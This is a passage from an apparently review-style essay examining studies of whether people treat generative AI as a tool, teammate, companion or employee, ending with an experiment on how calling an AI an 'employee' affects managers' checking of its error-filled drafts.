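A person's view of the AI can also change within a session. Han and colleagues explain this with two working states from *When is a Tool a Tool?* (Lawton, Grace and Ibarrola, 2023), a study of people drawing with an AI system. In "co-creative agentive flow", the person is absorbed in the exchange with the AI and accepts its suggestions. In "tool-supported creative flow", the person uses the AI to support work that remains their own.

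Reframer is a drawing system that works on the picture at the same time as the user, and either can take the initiative. *Reflecting on Creative-Boundaries with an AI Co-Doodler* (2026) summarises how Reframer's users moved between treating it as a collaborator and treating it as a tool. They adapted to its functions, which also disrupted them, so a feature that helped at one point got in the way at another. Suppose someone is sketching a dog and the AI adds lines that make it look like a fox. She may like the fox and keep drawing it. If the AI then draws over the tail, which she wanted to keep, she will start giving it narrower instructions.

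The pair who accepted the broken moon went through both states. In another scene, they wanted a specific picture of an elderly father and his grown-up son standing together in a sad atmosphere. Midjourney kept drawing the son as a child, and they kept rewording the prompt. They were using Midjourney as a tool, and it was working badly. They had no fixed picture for the moon scene, and they let the software change it. If an interviewer later asks someone like this for one label, that label has to cover both episodes.

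Han and colleagues think their participants spent most of the time in the tool state, and suspect the workshop caused this, because the AI did nothing until both people had decided to prompt it. This is plausible. *Agency in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a review, describes a spectrum of creative systems from passive tools to cooperative partners. An AI that can interrupt should put people in the collaborator state more often, provided they don't find the interruptions annoying. For brainstorming, Han and colleagues recommend an AI that joins the discussion unprompted, and for testing a concept, one that reproduces the user's intention more exactly.

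### Roles written into the request

If users see the AI differently, they should also word their requests differently. In *Generative AI in Training and Coaching*, Komar, Heidelmann and Schaaff (2025) asked five German trainers and coaches who used AI to prepare learning materials how they would word a prompt for an image of a flipchart with a given text on it. They sorted the answers by how humanlike the AI seemed to each person.

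Komar and colleagues describe the answers without printing them in full. The prompts in this table are invented to match their descriptions.

| How humanlike the AI seems | What the person does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives exact instructions and expects no creativity | "Image of a white flipchart. Black text in the centre: 'Feedback is a gift'. Nothing else." |
| Moderate | Is more polite and leaves some of the design open | "Could you please make a flipchart that says 'Feedback is a gift'? Choose colours that go well together." |
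| High | Leaves the interpretation to the AI | "I need a flipchart with 'Feedback is a gift' that wakes people up after lunch. Do whatever catches the eye." |

The researchers conclude that the more humanlike the AI seems, the more open the prompt becomes, but their own interviews make this doubtful. The coach in the high-anthropomorphism group was neutral to negative about humanlike AI and wanted a clear separation between people and machines, while a trainer in the low group liked the AI's human traits and thought they made it more trustworthy. The researchers appear to have inferred how humanlike participants found the AI partly from their prompts, which would make the link circular. The coach also said that AI makes up for weaknesses in writing, which could be another reason for leaving a request open.

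Even the most open of these prompts is an order. The question assumed that the trainer already wanted a flipchart, so the answers could range from operating a tool to briefing a service provider but left little room for treating the AI as a teammate. A user who saw the AI as a teammate might ask a question that lets it advise against the flipchart, such as this one, also invented: "Half the group has just had bad appraisals. Is 'Feedback is a gift' the right way to open?"

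Advertising professionals often assign the AI a role in their prompts. Clarke and Joffe (2025) interviewed 17 people at 12 creative agencies in the United States and Canada between spring and August 2024. One art director tells ChatGPT to be a professional pharmaceutical writer, aged 35, and gives it a document on writing style, as he would with a human writer. A researcher who sorts customer complaints has the AI go through a spreadsheet line by line and assign every comment to one of five categories. She treats it like a "really underpaid year one management consulting analyst" and admits to micromanaging it.

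The agency workers chose these roles using their knowledge of who would normally do the job, including what a first-year analyst can do unsupervised and what somebody has to check. Clarke and Joffe argue that a worker who writes such a prompt is configuring a coworker and not just operating a machine. That may go too far in some cases. One designer types the name of the architect Zaha Hadid when she wants a building with flowing shapes, because asking for a "wavy building" produces something quite different. The name may be no more than an effective keyword for her.

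When the agency workers described the AI as a coworker, it was usually a junior one. One creative director asked ChatGPT to play a client's marketing executive, whose approval he needed, but he gave this "fake person" feedback much as he would a junior writer on his team, telling it that a line was too trendy or too dry. He then combined the phrases he liked and rewrote them himself. The AI played a person of high rank without gaining any authority over the work, and the same could happen when a company gives an AI a formal title.

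Failures also changed how people divided work with the AI. Another art director found that the image software turned cotton flowers into sludge when she asked for new versions. She learned which words caused errors and now uses the software for tedious retouching, such as fixing bad shadows and rips.

### Who gets the credit

Teammates expect to share credit, whereas a tool has no claim to it and a supplier usually gives up much of its claim in return for a fee. Anyone who calls the AI a teammate therefore risks conceding part of the authorship, which people whose careers depend on their reputation have good reason to avoid. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (2025), which deals with AI systems for creative writing, distinguishes writers' sense of agency while they use the system from their sense of ownership over the finished text. A novelist might direct every change to a chapter and still feel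 that the result isn't quite hers.

The advertising agencies often kept AI output out of the finished product. One executive creative director used AI images in pitches to clients but said that none had ever reached consumers. Some clients accepted AI for working out concepts but refused it in the final work. An art director agreed, because delivering AI work would undermine the agency's idea of the value that humans add. Not every agency objected. One had copied the voices that shoppers hear in particular stores, and its creative director said that it made half of its work with them.

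People in the games industry have disagreed more openly about credit. *Generative AI in Game Development* (Ternar, Denisova and colleagues, 2025) combined ten qualitative studies of people making games with publicly available AI. "Assistant" was the most lasting description of the AI. Independent developers in online communities often wrote about it as a co-worker, and Danish engineering students treated it as an extra teammate whose output they constantly had to verify. Other practitioners refused to call it a colleague and insisted on "tool" when authorship, recognition of their skill or responsibility was at stake. Developers also disagreed about whether prompting, selecting and editing count as creative work, and artists tended to see authorship differently from programmers.

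The evidence behind this is uneven. Ternar and colleagues rated the methods of four of the studies as high quality, three as medium and three as low. The study of online communities, with more than 3,000 posts, was among the best. One of the studies that found developers treating AI as a colleague had only three participants. Another study, of an event where people quickly built games with ChatGPT, reported that some felt less authorship of their games. Only two people answered the survey afterwards.

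Still, it makes sense that independent developers should be readier than others to call AI a co-worker, since many of them have no human colleagues. One of the German trainers similarly said that AI made up for the lack of discussion with peers, while the stage designers, who did have a partner, mostly saw a tool. Developers who work alone may be lonely, which would fit the wish for company in Epley's theory. They may also use the word "co-worker" more freely because they have no artist beside them whose contribution it might belittle. These studies cannot settle which explanation is better, because none of them compared the same people working alone and with others.

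A single interview also can't show whether someone's objection will last. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed Chinese digital painters from 2021 to 2025, starting with 17 and ending with 13. Every year the painters gave an interview and filled in a questionnaire with scales from 0 to 10. Their overall attitude to using AI in creative work fell from 2.2 in 2021 to 1.2 in 2022, when AI pictures were flooding social media and the painters called them garbage. It then rose to 5.1 in 2023 and 8.1 in 2024, and fell slightly to 7.6 in 2025.

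The painters were not enthusiastic about AI as a new colleague. One said in 2024 that he had no choice but to use it, since his colleagues already did and it finished in a minute what took him ten days. Another told it the general idea and showed clients the rough sketches it made. Meng and colleagues describe the AI in this period as a "supporting collaborator", but this use is closer to commissioning a draft. By 2025 some painters were complaining about the consequences. One was making three concept drawings a day instead of one a week, for almost the same salary.

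The painters grew more concerned about authorship even as they came to think more highly of the AI. Their agreement that it could reproduce some aspects of artistic style rose from 0.3 in 2022 to 6.4 in 2024. Over the whole study, the importance they gave to clarifying copyright and authorship rose from 7.8 to 9.6. This suggests that their concern was not only about the quality of the AI's pictures. Some responded by reserving parts of the work for themselves. One painter sketched by hand, let the AI add colour, then corrected and refined the picture herself. Another always painted some part without AI, such as a character's face, because she felt that part still held her identity.

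The paper quotes a painter in 2025, although its table lists that painter as having left after 2022. One person's answers could not account for the rise from 1.2 to 8.1, but the painters who dropped out may have felt differently from those who stayed. The survey also asked only whether AI was a tool that could assist creative work, not whether it was a teammate, so it could not have detected a shift towards seeing AI as a teammate.

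Freelancers have a more immediate reason to worry about credit, because clients hire them for work that nobody else would deliver. In *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers*, Imteyaz, Muller and colleagues (2026) worked with 27 freelancers between April and August 2024, first in online group sessions and then on Slack. Seven were designers, writers or editors, and the rest included developers and project managers. The participants discussed what was wrong with existing AI, then imagined better tools and finally planned how to achieve them. One participant pointed out that some clients' advertisements forbid proposals written with ChatGPT. He also wondered how to be sure that ChatGPT wouldn't give his client's text to somebody else.

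The freelancers wanted what the researchers call "auxiliary AI", which supports a team without leading it. One pictured ChatGPT as the "fourth player" in a team with three humans, producing figures in the background while the others talked. Another accepted AI in recruitment but wanted a human to decide whom to bring into a joint bid, since that choice could determine whether the team won the work. These freelancers would count the AI as a team member as long as it had no final say. However, they were imagining software for teams of humans, and the first exercise had asked them to look for problems. Their answers are therefore better evidence of which decisions they wanted to keep than of how they would treat such an AI when working with it.

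## Experiments that call the same AI a tool or a teammate

Seeing an AI as a teammate may change how people treat it, or people may come to see it as a teammate because it has already served them well. Interviews can't separate these explanations, but experiments partly can. Researchers describe the same AI to everyone, randomly calling it a "teammate" for some people and a "tool" for others, and compare what the two groups think of it. In large groups, other differences between people roughly cancel out, so a clear gap between the groups' opinions comes from the word.

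Experiments that call the same AI a tool or a teammate vary only how the AI's role is presented. A participant can read the word "teammate" and still think of the AI as office software.

### Teammate or support

*What's in a Name?* (2026), published in *Human Factors*, examines how labelling an AI a teammate, support or tool affects people's acceptance of it, and whether the labels do so by changing how much agency and experience people perceive in the AI. The researchers surveyed 751 employees and ran two vignette experiments, in which people read about a situation, with some details varied at random, and report their reactions. Evidence that a label changes anything has to come from the experiments, because a survey can only show which opinions go together.

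In the first experiment, 485 students read about a human or an AI joining a team. The description called the newcomer either a teammate or support. Students rated the human at 5.87 for agency (planning and deciding) and 5.91 for experience (feeling and sensing), and the AI at 4.52 and 2.65. They credited the AI with a fair amount of agency but much less experience. Attig and colleagues consider agency necessary for a sense of teaming.

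The label made less difference. Students rated the AI's agency at 4.68 when the text called it a teammate and 4.35 when the text called it support, a difference of 0.33, or about a quarter of the gap between the AI and the human. The p-value was .062, so if the label had no effect, about 6% of such experiments would still show a difference at least this large by chance. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.7, so the label may have no effect or may close about half the gap between the AI and the human.

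"Support" is also a fairly social word. Companies use it for help desks and the people who staff them, so it is the closest of the three labels to the service provider role. A student who reads it may already picture somebody who makes small decisions alone. "Tool" gives much less reason to picture anybody, so it should provide a sharper contrast.

### A label with opposite effects

In the second experiment, 505 students read about an AI described as a teammate or as a tool. Calling it a teammate raised its perceived usefulness by 0.10 through perceived agency but lowered it by 0.27 directly, a pattern known as inconsistent mediation.

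A simpler case shows how this can arise. Suppose a café turns up its music. Customers talk less and drink faster, so they order more, but some leave early because of the noise. The two effects on sales may nearly cancel out, and an owner who looked only at total sales would then conclude that the volume doesn't matter. The speed of drinking is a mediator here, because the music changes it and it changes sales.

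Mediation analysis tries to measure such routes separately. With perceived agency as the only mediator, it uses three quantities:

- *a* is the difference that the teammate label makes to perceived agency.
- *b* is the difference in perceived usefulness that goes with one more point of agency, among people who read the same label.
- *c′* is the difference in usefulness that remains between the two labels when people perceive the same amount of agency.

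The effect through agency is *a* multiplied by *b*. If the label raised agency by half a point, for instance, and each point of agency went with 0.2 more usefulness, the product would be 0.10. (The half point and the 0.2 are invented.) The total effect of the label is then:

total = (*a* × *b*) + *c′*

Mediation is inconsistent when the two parts of this sum have opposite signs.

*What's in a Name?* has a second possible mediator, perceived experience. The label may also change how far people think the AI can feel, and that may change how useful they find it. The total effect is therefore the sum of 0.10, −0.27 and a third term, which could be positive or negative. For the label to make no difference overall, the path through experience would have to contribute +0.17, more than agency did. It isn't obvious why it would, since people have little reason to find an AI more useful for a task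 like sorting invoices because they think it can get bored.

The "direct" effect includes every influence of the label that doesn't pass through the measured mediators. The meaning of the words may be one such influence. A tool is by definition something people use, so an AI called a tool may sound useful before anyone has considered what it does. "Teammate" may also set a higher standard, because colleagues are expected to notice problems that nobody has pointed out. Some readers may also dislike the word because they fear for their jobs.

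Alexandra Harris-Watson, the Purdue psychologist, told Hoffa that people put likability before competence when choosing human colleagues, but put competence first when the partner is an AI. This suggests another possible explanation. If "teammate" makes readers think of getting along and "tool" makes them think of getting work done, "tool" emphasises the quality they care about more in software.

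### Why the separate paths are weak evidence

Students were randomly assigned a label to read, but not a level of perceived agency, so *b* is an ordinary correlation. A student who likes AI may rate it highly on both agency and usefulness, even if neither opinion affects the other. Students may also decide first that the AI sounds useful and then conclude that it must be good at planning.

An error in *b* also distorts the direct effect. The random assignment fixes the label's total effect, and the analysis only divides that total into parts. If a general liking for AI makes the path through agency look larger than it is, the direct effect looks more negative by the same amount. Some of the opposition between the two effects could therefore come from the method, but probably not all of it. Even if the whole +0.10 were spurious, correcting it would only move the direct effect from −0.27 to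 −0.17, with the path through experience held constant.

The practical advice depends on whether perceived agency makes an AI seem more useful. If it does, the railway from the earlier example should tell its marketing staff what the chatbot can plan and decide, and avoid calling it a teammate. The chatbot would then seem more useful without the drawback of the teammate label. If people who like AI simply tend to rate it higher on both agency and usefulness, describing the chatbot's planning will not make it seem more useful. To find out, researchers would have to vary how much agency the AI is described as having and then measure how useful people find it.

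### When readers ignore the label

A label can affect users through the AI's perceived role only if it changes that role, and in the vignette study by Hoffmann and colleagues it did not measurably do so. Participants imagined a job in recruiting or in science and read about a typical working day with an AI system. Besides using the label, the teammate version described a system that communicated with its human colleague and did some things unprompted, while the tool version described more mechanical cooperation.

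Of 484 people who took part, 217 remained after the researchers had applied their exclusion rules. Some of these had read about a human assistant, so the comparison of tool and teammate rests on about 150 people. Their ratings hardly differed:

| Measure | AI presented as a tool | AI presented as a teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Seen as a teammate (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 2.68 |
| Seen as a tool (1 to 5) | 4.57 | 4.48 |
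| Position on a line from tool (1) to teammate (100) | 27.7 | 30.6 |

All three differences go in the expected direction, but each is small enough to be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, such as a true difference of nearly 0.4 points on the first measure. A large effect would fit the data much less well.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. Their teammate description left out emotion, which is one of the marks of a teammate in the theory they used. Participants also read about a day at work instead of living through it. And many may have already firmly believed that software can't be a colleague, which a page of text was unlikely to change. The last reason would be the most discouraging for an employer, since staff have usually formed an opinion of chatbots long before the company chooses a name for one.

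The study is nevertheless better known for finding that people who saw the AI as a teammate also reported more team cohesion, a sense of belonging together and wanting to work together. The correlation was 0.80, which is very high for a psychological study. But the labels had not produced the differences in perception, so random assignment did not determine who saw the AI as a teammate. Those who did may also have differed from the others in many other ways.

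People who trusted the AI more also saw it more as a teammate (a correlation of 0.60) and felt more cohesion with it (0.62), but a good experience with ChatGPT the week before could have raised all three. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that people see the AI as a teammate first and feel cohesion afterwards, but they base this order on theory, because their data fit the reverse equally well. The analysis was also exploratory. The study began in a university seminar with other hypotheses, and the researchers turned to role perception after finding that the tool and teammate labels had little or no direct effect on the outcomes.

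The teammate and cohesion scales may also overlap. It would be odd to agree strongly with the cohesion statement "I have a good relationship with the AI" and reject the teammate statement about forming a social unit with it. Random error in questionnaires lowers correlations, and correcting for it with the study's reported reliabilities raises the correlation between the two scales from 0.80 to about 0.92. The scales may therefore be measuring nearly the same thing, a possibility Hoffmann and colleagues also mention. If so, the finding that people who see the AI as a teammate feel more cohesion would be nearly true by definition.

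Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that organisations which use AI as a team member should try to increase cohesion, and that it helps if staff see the AI as a teammate. But their results offer no way to bring this about by describing the AI differently. The high correlation concerns how people perceive the AI, whereas a manager who renames the chatbot changes how it is presented. An "AI employee" label or a job title might have a stronger influence than "teammate" because it also implies rank and responsibility, but it would still only be a change in presentation.

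In *The Purposeful Presentation of AI Teammates* (2024, first appeared in 2023), Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues reported two studies of how presentation affects people's acceptance of an AI teammate. They found no advantage in presenting the AI as a teammate.

### Labels in live work

*Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate* (Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result from an experiment in which people did more than read. Online and in real time, 778 people worked with a commercially available language model on a task in which the human and the model depended on each other. The researchers presented the model to some participants as a tool and to others as a teammate.

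Participants whose AI was presented as a "teammate" trusted it more and wrote to it in a more positive tone. Their prior experience with AI still predicted what they thought of it. Flathmann and colleagues conclude that presenting a highly capable AI as a teammate can improve how people perceive and interact with it.

The contrast with Hoffmann and colleagues may be partly due to sample size. This experiment had about five times as many people, so it could detect effects less than half as large. The live task may matter too. Someone who has just read "teammate" may start with a friendlier message, and a chatbot tends to match the tone of the messages it receives. Its friendly reply then gives the user a reason to trust it that someone reading a vignette doesn't get. This explanation is speculative, but it would account for the label having little effect in vignettes and a larger one in live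 use.

The results may not conflict, because the two studies measured different outcomes. People can trust a language model more after reading the word "teammate" and still think of it as a tool. Friendlier messages aren't conclusive evidence of what they think it is, since the crews with a synthetic pilot used personal language that was unrelated to their trust in it. If people already trust the model too much, a label that raises their trust makes it less well calibrated.

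### Machine, tool or companion

Comparing "teammate" with "tool" doesn't show whether "teammate" raises people's opinion of an AI, "tool" lowers it, or both. Chen and colleagues could separate such effects in their experiment on companions because they included a group that received no message. In November 2024 they assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of computing to watch one of three videos about language models, or none. Each video lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, but the middle part presented the models as machines, tools or companions.

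The differences between the videos came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how people explain complex behaviour. People can explain a chess program by its circuits, by its purpose, or by desires they attribute to it, such as wanting to protect its queen. The machine video explained how the models produce text, the tool video explained which tasks they suit, and the companion video described them as possible social partners with intentions.

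Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models have each of the 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other three groups combined. Ratings were about the same after the machine and tool videos as with no video.

The increase was selective. The researchers sorted the capacities into three groups according to how people had rated them:

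| Capacities | After the companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions and free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The "emotional" group also includes intentions and free will, which belong more to agency than to experience. Even after the companion video, the average rating for the group's capacities stayed far below the middle of the scale. Viewers were only a little less firm in denying them to the software, and few can have concluded that it had an inner life. The companion video explicitly mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the effect persisted when Chen and colleagues left those five out, so viewers had inferred more than the video told them.

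People who watched the companion video perceived more mind in the models but trusted their output less, rating their trust at 4.31, against 4.77 for those who watched the tool video. *What's in a Name?* found a similar pattern, in which a social label raised perceived agency but lowered perceived usefulness by other routes. In the live experiment by Flathmann and colleagues, however, "teammate" produced more trust than "tool". The choice of label could explain the difference, because a teammate shares a task and so is expected to be competent, whereas a companion can be good company without being reliable on facts.

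Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, and saw a response from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One response, for example, stated that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving there is completely banned. The researchers counted how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

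The companion video again led people to attribute greater mental capacities to language models, but the videos had almost no effect on how much they relied on Theta overall. Participants agreed with Theta in 76.6% of cases after the companion video, 74.4% after the tool video, 75.1% after the machine video and 75.8% after no video. Contradictions had a far larger effect, with participants agreeing with 85% of consistent responses and 62% of contradictory ones.

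The one exception was the group that watched the machine video, who agreed with contradictory responses only 57% of the time, although they accepted consistent ones about as often as everyone else. The video's explanation of how a model produces text may have made them more likely to notice contradictions. This better calibration did not extend to judging whether answers were true. Participants in general could not tell Theta's correct answers from its incorrect ones, because the researchers had picked questions that few people could answer from memory.

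Using the system also weakened the effect of the message. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had worked through Theta's answers rated the cognitive capacities of language models at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not. Half of those answers were self-contradictory, so some disappointment was to be expected, and a better system might have strengthened the impression left by the video.

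### Describing capacities instead of a role

Readers given only a role label have to infer what an AI can do. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) stated the capacities outright. They ran four vignette experiments with 2,702 American adults about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and looks up information. They define autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself, which is close to agency, and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel, which is close to experience.

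In the first experiment, some participants read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and act independently. When a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, Corion switched itself on, gave up its maths and decided to read about wind and heat. Others read that Corion could never turn itself on and stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. The second experiment used the same breeze, but Corion felt either intense pleasure or nothing. Everybody then read about a working day on which Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

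On a scale from 0 to 100, the first description raised Corion's perceived autonomy from 12 to 75, and the second raised its perceived sentience from 6 to 69. In the study by Hoffmann and colleagues, the role descriptions shifted ratings of the AI by three points on a scale of the same length, though that scale measured something else. Pauketat and colleagues told people that Corion could act independently and then asked whether it could, so the size of the change partly shows that participants had read the text.

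The effects on other judgements are more informative. The table gives them as standardised differences, where 1 means the two groups' averages were one standard deviation apart. Psychologists often treat 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large.

| Judgement | Effect of describing autonomy | Effect of describing sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| Corion has the capacity that the text did not describe | 1.30 | 1.64 |
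| AIs deserve decent treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (uncertain) |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| AIs may harm people | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Governments should ban some advanced AI | 0.12 (uncertain) | 0.30 |

Participants who had read only about Corion's independence also thought it much more capable of feeling, and those who had read only about its feelings thought it much more independent. People evidently infer one capacity from the other when a description mentions only one. The word "teammate" specifies neither, so *What's in a Name?* has good reason to measure experience as well as agency.

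The last two experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, described both autonomy and sentience, in all four combinations. With both capacities specified, participants inferred much less about one from the other. Describing autonomy accounted for about 2% of the remaining variation in perceived sentience, and describing sentience accounted for 4% to 5% of the variation in perceived autonomy. Sentience also influenced whether people saw a mind in Corion much more than autonomy did, as experience had in the survey by Gray and colleagues.

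Autonomy made AI seem more threatening than sentience did, although sentience had more effect on whether people saw a mind in it. In all three experiments that varied autonomy, describing Corion as autonomous made people think AI more likely to do harm. Sentience increased this fear only in the experiment that did not mention autonomy, and Pauketat and colleagues suspect that participants had assumed a sentient AI would also act on its own. The added fear was slight, about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and it didn't make people more willing to ban anything. Sentience had no consistent effect on support for bans, which rose in one experiment, fell in the next and stayed level in the last.

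In the largest of the four experiments, the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check. This removed 114 people, or 23%, from the group that had read about a Corion with neither capacity, compared with 2% to 6% from the other three groups. Such uneven losses could affect these comparisons, because random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are alike. The losses are unlikely to have produced the main results, which also appear in the earlier experiments, where few people dropped out of any group.

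Pauketat and colleagues varied autonomy by random assignment, which avoided the main weakness of a mediation analysis. But they measured mind, moral concern and threat, not usefulness, so they can't confirm that more agency makes an AI seem more useful. Describing a chatbot as able to set its own goals may help staff see it as a teammate, but they found that it also makes people slightly more afraid of AI.

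## Managers checking the work of an AI employee

Most label experiments measure what people think of an AI. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more practical concern for employers, whether staff will check an AI's work less carefully once it has a name and a job. In the experiment, 813 managers in human resources and finance reviewed the same kind of error-filled documents, which the researchers attributed to an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

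Across all the managers, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The label did seem to affect managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. When the AI was called an employee, they caught fewer errors, asked for a second reviewer more often and took less responsibility for the documents. These managers made up less than a quarter of the sample, but several press and consultancy accounts describe their results as if they applied to all the managers.

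### Who puts AI on the chart

An AI agent is a system that can take actions by itself, such as sending a message or scheduling a payment, whereas an ordinary chatbot only returns text. Wiles and colleagues use "AI employee" for an agent that an organisation has given a standing role, with set tasks, access to data or some authority to act. Their invented example, Heath Ledger, works in a finance department, where it matches each invoice to an order, drafts a memo about any discrepancy and asks the sender for missing papers. It can't release a payment until a manager signs off. Although it has a job title and monthly performance reviews, Heath Ledger is closer to a service provider than to a teammate, because it processes what people send it and has no say in the department's goals.

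Before the experiment, the researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in the United States, Canada and the European Union. Of these, 31% said their organisation's leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company has AI agents on its organisation chart or a "work chart", which shows who does which task.

These figures are shares of managers. The share of companies is probably lower than 23%, because large companies employ more managers and are also more likely to list AI agents. The respondents came from a commercial network of experts and all worked in two departments, so they are a poor basis for estimating the share across the whole economy. The figure is still plausible for big firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations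 with revenues above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share was 22%.

Companies that list AI agents on their organisation chart often still present AI as a tool. Among managers at these companies, 76% said the organisation presents AI as a tool and 51% said it presents AI as a teammate, so at least a quarter said both. At companies without agents on the chart, the figures were 56% and 24%.

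### Three descriptions of the author

The experiment took place in January 2026. Managers in human resources reviewed job descriptions, and those in finance reviewed budget documents. They had 20 minutes to mark errors in as many of five documents as they could.

Managers in the tool group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool they had recently started using. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had drafted them, that it had joined their team six months earlier as a direct report, and that it appeared on the department's organisation chart. The text about the human Alex also mentioned the six months and the chart, and added that Alex had come from a similar job at another company.

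The versions therefore differ in more than the label. "You used an AI tool" makes the manager the author of the draft, and it would be sensible to check a new tool more closely than the work of a subordinate of six months. The version with the human Alex partly controls for this, because it also describes someone else's draft and a six-month history. If those details were enough to make managers careless, they should have been careless with the human Alex too.

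### What the label changed, and for whom

Wiles and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines recall, the share of all errors that a manager caught, with precision, the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors:

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly. Precision is 0.70, recall is 0.35 and F1 is 0.47. These scores are close to the tool group's averages of 0.70 for precision, 0.41 for recall and 0.48 for F1. A manager who flagged every line would catch all the errors but would have very low precision, and therefore a low F1.

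Managers also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leadership and others. They chose whether to have somebody else review the documents. Almost everyone wanted a review when requesting one carried no penalty, so the researchers asked again with reward tickets at stake. A manager who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, but lost three if they had caught more than half.

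In the table, the first number in each cell is the average for managers who read about an AI tool. The second is that average plus the estimated effect of reading about ALEX-3.

| Outcome | All managers | Company lists AI agents | Other managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.48 to 0.48 | 0.44 to 0.37 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Requested a review with tickets at stake | 46% to 48% | 50% to 72% | 45% to 42% |
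| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 59% to 58% | 51% to 42% | 62% to 62% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% to 17% | 19% to 27% | 12% to 14% |

Across all managers, the employee label had no clear effect on the share of errors caught, and the result is precise enough to make a fall of more than about 10% unlikely. The label's one clear effect across the sample was to raise the share of managers who would be comfortable managing an AI employee from 58% to 69%. It didn't noticeably change how much they wanted to adopt AI, but about nine in ten already wanted to, so there was little room for an increase.

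In companies that list AI agents, managers' F1 fell 16%, from 0.44 to 0.37. Recall fell from 0.37 to 0.30 and precision from 0.70 to 0.62, so these managers missed more errors and also raised more false alarms. This suggests they read less carefully in general, because if they had only been more lenient with ALEX-3 and flagged just the worst mistakes, precision should have risen.

It is less clear whether the extra reviews were a problem. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described them to Fortune as people "passing the buck", which makes work for a colleague. But a manager who has caught only 30% of the errors ought to ask for a second reader, and the tickets rewarded such requests. Wiles and colleagues also checked whether managers' requests matched how well they had reviewed the work. In companies with AI agents on the organisation chart, the ALEX-3 label improved this match by about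 17 percentage points. These managers caught fewer errors than the tool group but more often made the right decision about whether to request another review. A company would still prefer them to catch the errors themselves, since a second review takes time, but in this experiment the requests were at least a partial safeguard.

### Feeling responsible for a draft

Wiles and colleagues attribute the results to a gap between who feels responsible and who can be held responsible. They expect managers to treat a tool's output as their own work, as they would a spreadsheet, and to check it because their name will be on it. An employee's draft is somebody else's work, so its author seems partly responsible for any mistakes. That makes some sense when the author is human, because the company can train, discipline or dismiss the person. It can't meaningfully do any of this to ALEX-3, so nobody bears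 the responsibility that managers assign to the AI unless the company names a person to take it.

In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles said that someone who makes a mistake in a spreadsheet blames herself, but if she starts calling the spreadsheet Steve, she may eventually believe that Steve made the mistake. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass described a company with an agent named Kevin, where people ask why Kevin made a mistake when something goes wrong. Another manager told the researchers that nobody would withhold the AI's bonus, but that the fault lay with the technology, not the human.

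The explanation also accounts for why the label mattered only in some companies. Managers whose company has had an agent on its organisation chart can compare "your AI employee" with a real arrangement, while for other managers it is only a phrase in a questionnaire. This resembles one reason Hoffmann and colleagues gave for their own label's failure, which is that a page of text is unlikely to change a settled view of what software is.

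The experiment shows that responsibility and accuracy fell together in the same group of managers, but not that the drop in responsibility caused the drop in accuracy. Managers answered the question about responsibility after the review, so those who had skimmed the documents might, for example, have wanted to blame someone else for the result.

The results for the human Alex only partly fit the theory. If an employee's draft feels like somebody else's work, managers should take less responsibility for it than for a tool's output. In companies without AI agents on the chart, managers took about 6 percentage points less responsibility for Alex's drafts than for the tool's, yet their F1 score was almost the same as the tool group's. In companies with AI agents on the chart, they took about 6 points more, and their F1 score was about 0.05 higher. These estimates are rough, and with Alex there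 was no AI to share the responsibility. Still, the 9-point drop with ALEX-3 doesn't seem to be explained just by somebody else having written the draft. Managers may also read a human's work more closely because the person can learn from corrections. Across the whole sample, they were about 8 points more willing to give feedback or coaching to Alex than to the AI tool.

Wiles suggested another explanation to HCAMag: managers assume their organisation wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee. In that case the carelessness would come from misplaced trust in the company's vetting, and publishing each agent's error rate would help more than naming a person responsible for the agent. The extra reviews count against this explanation, because managers who trusted the draft would have had little reason to want someone else to check it. Wiles herself doubted that they thought the work was so good.

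### How far to trust the subgroup

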